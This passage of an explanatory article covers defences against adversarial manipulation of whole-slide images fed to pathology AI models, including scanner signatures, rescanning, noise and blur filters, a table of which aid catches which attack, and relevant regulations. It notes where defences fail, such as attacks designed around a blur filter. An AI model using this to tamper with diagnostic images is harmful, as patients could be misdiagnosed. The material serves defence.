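If a hospital converts a scanner's own format to DICOM, or removes a patient's name before sending a slide elsewhere, the hash of the whole file no longer matches, even though the change is legitimate. The program that makes the change could check the old signature and add its own, but then every program that re-signs the file has to be trustworthy. Alternatively, the signature could cover only the image data, as long as the conversion copies those data exactly. A signature also cannot reveal a change made inside the scanner before signing, or in the computer's memory after the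 last check.

### Scanning the glass again

Digital pathology has an advantage over radiology in detecting manipulation because the original slide still exists. In the United States, federal rules require laboratories to keep tissue slides for at least ten years. An attack on the image file doesn't change the slide, so a pathologist can rescan it or examine it under a microscope to see the unaltered tissue.

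Wang and colleagues propose a routine for when a detector raises an alarm. The laboratory first rescans the slide locally. If the new scan passes, the fault probably lies in the storage or transfer of the original scan. If the new scan also fails, the laboratory scans a reference slide known to be clean. An alarm on the reference slide suggests a problem with the scanner. If there is no alarm, the result suggests a problem with the patient's slide.

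A laboratory can rescan a slide and compare the model's results on the two scans. Comparing hashes would not work, because the position and focus change slightly between scans, so the pixels never match exactly. A different result is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove an attack, since the result for a borderline case may change between scans anyway. Rescanning every slide would take too long, and a consultant in another hospital may not have the glass slide. Rescanning is best used to check a slide that is already under suspicion for another reason.

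### Adding noise or blurring the image

Some defences try to disable the attack instead of detecting it. Liu and colleagues restored the accuracy of the attacked models by adding random noise that changed each pixel value by at most one grey level. They tested this only on tumour detection and kidney cancer typing, and describe the work as preliminary.

Surprisingly, such faint noise could undo an attack that may change pixels by 4 levels or more, presumably because the attack depends on the exact pixel values of one slide. The fixed pattern of Wang and colleagues works on thousands of different tiles, so it is less likely to be this fragile. Noise of one level would also not hide a patch or a bright yellow pixel.

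Wang and colleagues tested blurring, which removes fine detail and the noise along with it. A low-pass filter largely restored the accuracy of all seven foundation models. To describe the cost, the team converted each filter into an equivalent microscope lens. The sharpness of a lens depends on its numerical aperture (NA), and the smallest distance at which two points still look separate is roughly

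d = 0.61 × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, about 0.55 micrometres for green. The three filters, from mildest to strongest, had numerical apertures of about 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025. By this formula, they would blur together any points closer than 2.7, 6.8 and 13.6 micrometres. The original tiles, at half a micrometre per pixel, could show points about 1 micrometre apart. The mildest filter therefore leaves a nucleus of 8 micrometres visible but wipes out most of the texture inside it, and the strongest merges neighbouring nuclei.

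The team calls this loss clinically unacceptable. That is true if the pathologist has to read the blurred image, but a laboratory could blur only the model's copy. The model would then have less detail to work with, so the good results on tissue types may not extend to harder tasks such as counting dividing cells, which requires more detail than telling fat from muscle.

Attacks designed around a particular defence can weaken it, as Wang and colleagues confirmed for their filter. They also tried "robustness tokens", extra trained inputs meant to help a model resist attacks. Under attack, these raised UNI2-h's accuracy only from 12.3% to 14.4% and lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 9.96%.

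Software can also test an image by adding a little noise or blur. If the model's answer changes, the original answer is suspect. Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi used this kind of comparison in 2018 to detect attacks on ordinary photographs. Using it on slides would require checking how often the model also changes its answer on clean borderline cases.

### Which aid suits which attack?

None of these studies compared the aids, so most entries below are judgements based on how each aid works. "Faint noise" means a change of a few grey levels across most or all pixels.

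| Aid | Patch | One or a few pixels | Faint noise | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist's own diagnosis | Good | Good | Good | Results that nobody can check from the slide |
| Viewing the tiles with most attention | Good | Fair if the pixel is bright | Poor | Attacks that keep attention normal |
| Comparing stored copies | Good | Fair | Poor to fair | Files in which all copies have changed |
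| Quality-control software | Fair | Poor | Poor | Anything unlike a common artefact |
| Autoencoder | Probably good | Good in one thesis | Uncertain | New scanners and colours |
| Detector trained on attacks | Untested | Untested | Very good if it covers many tiles | Unfamiliar attacks; single tiles |
| Signature from the scanner | Good | Good | Good | Changes before signing or after the last check |
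| Rescanning | Good | Good | Good | Faults in the scanner or on the glass; time |
| Adding faint noise | Poor | Poor | Good in one early test | Stronger or less fragile attacks |
| Blurring | Poor | Fair | Good | Loss of detail; attacks that anticipate it |

Checking a signature or rescanning the slide can reveal all three kinds of attack because neither depends on what the change looks like. The programs that inspect pixels are more useful when no signature exists, as with older archived slides.

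### What regulators and standards require

The rules mostly require integrity without specifying how to ensure it. The DICOM standard defines digital signatures that can cover an image's pixel data, but makes them optional. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires healthcare organisations to protect electronic health information from improper alteration. It also lists electronic mechanisms for confirming that nobody has altered the data, but an organisation may use an alternative if it documents why the mechanism is not reasonable in its case.

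Since 2023, US law has required makers seeking approval for a connected medical device to show that they have processes to keep it secure. The Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices verify that incoming data have not changed in storage or transit. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance for AI-enabled devices also names altered inputs that deceive a model as a threat for makers to consider.

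The European Union's rules for diagnostic software require makers to manage information security and to specify protection against unauthorised access. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, but this duty does not yet apply to medical devices. None of these rules specifically requires a scanner to sign each whole-slide image, or a viewer to check the signature before a pathologist makes a diagnosis.
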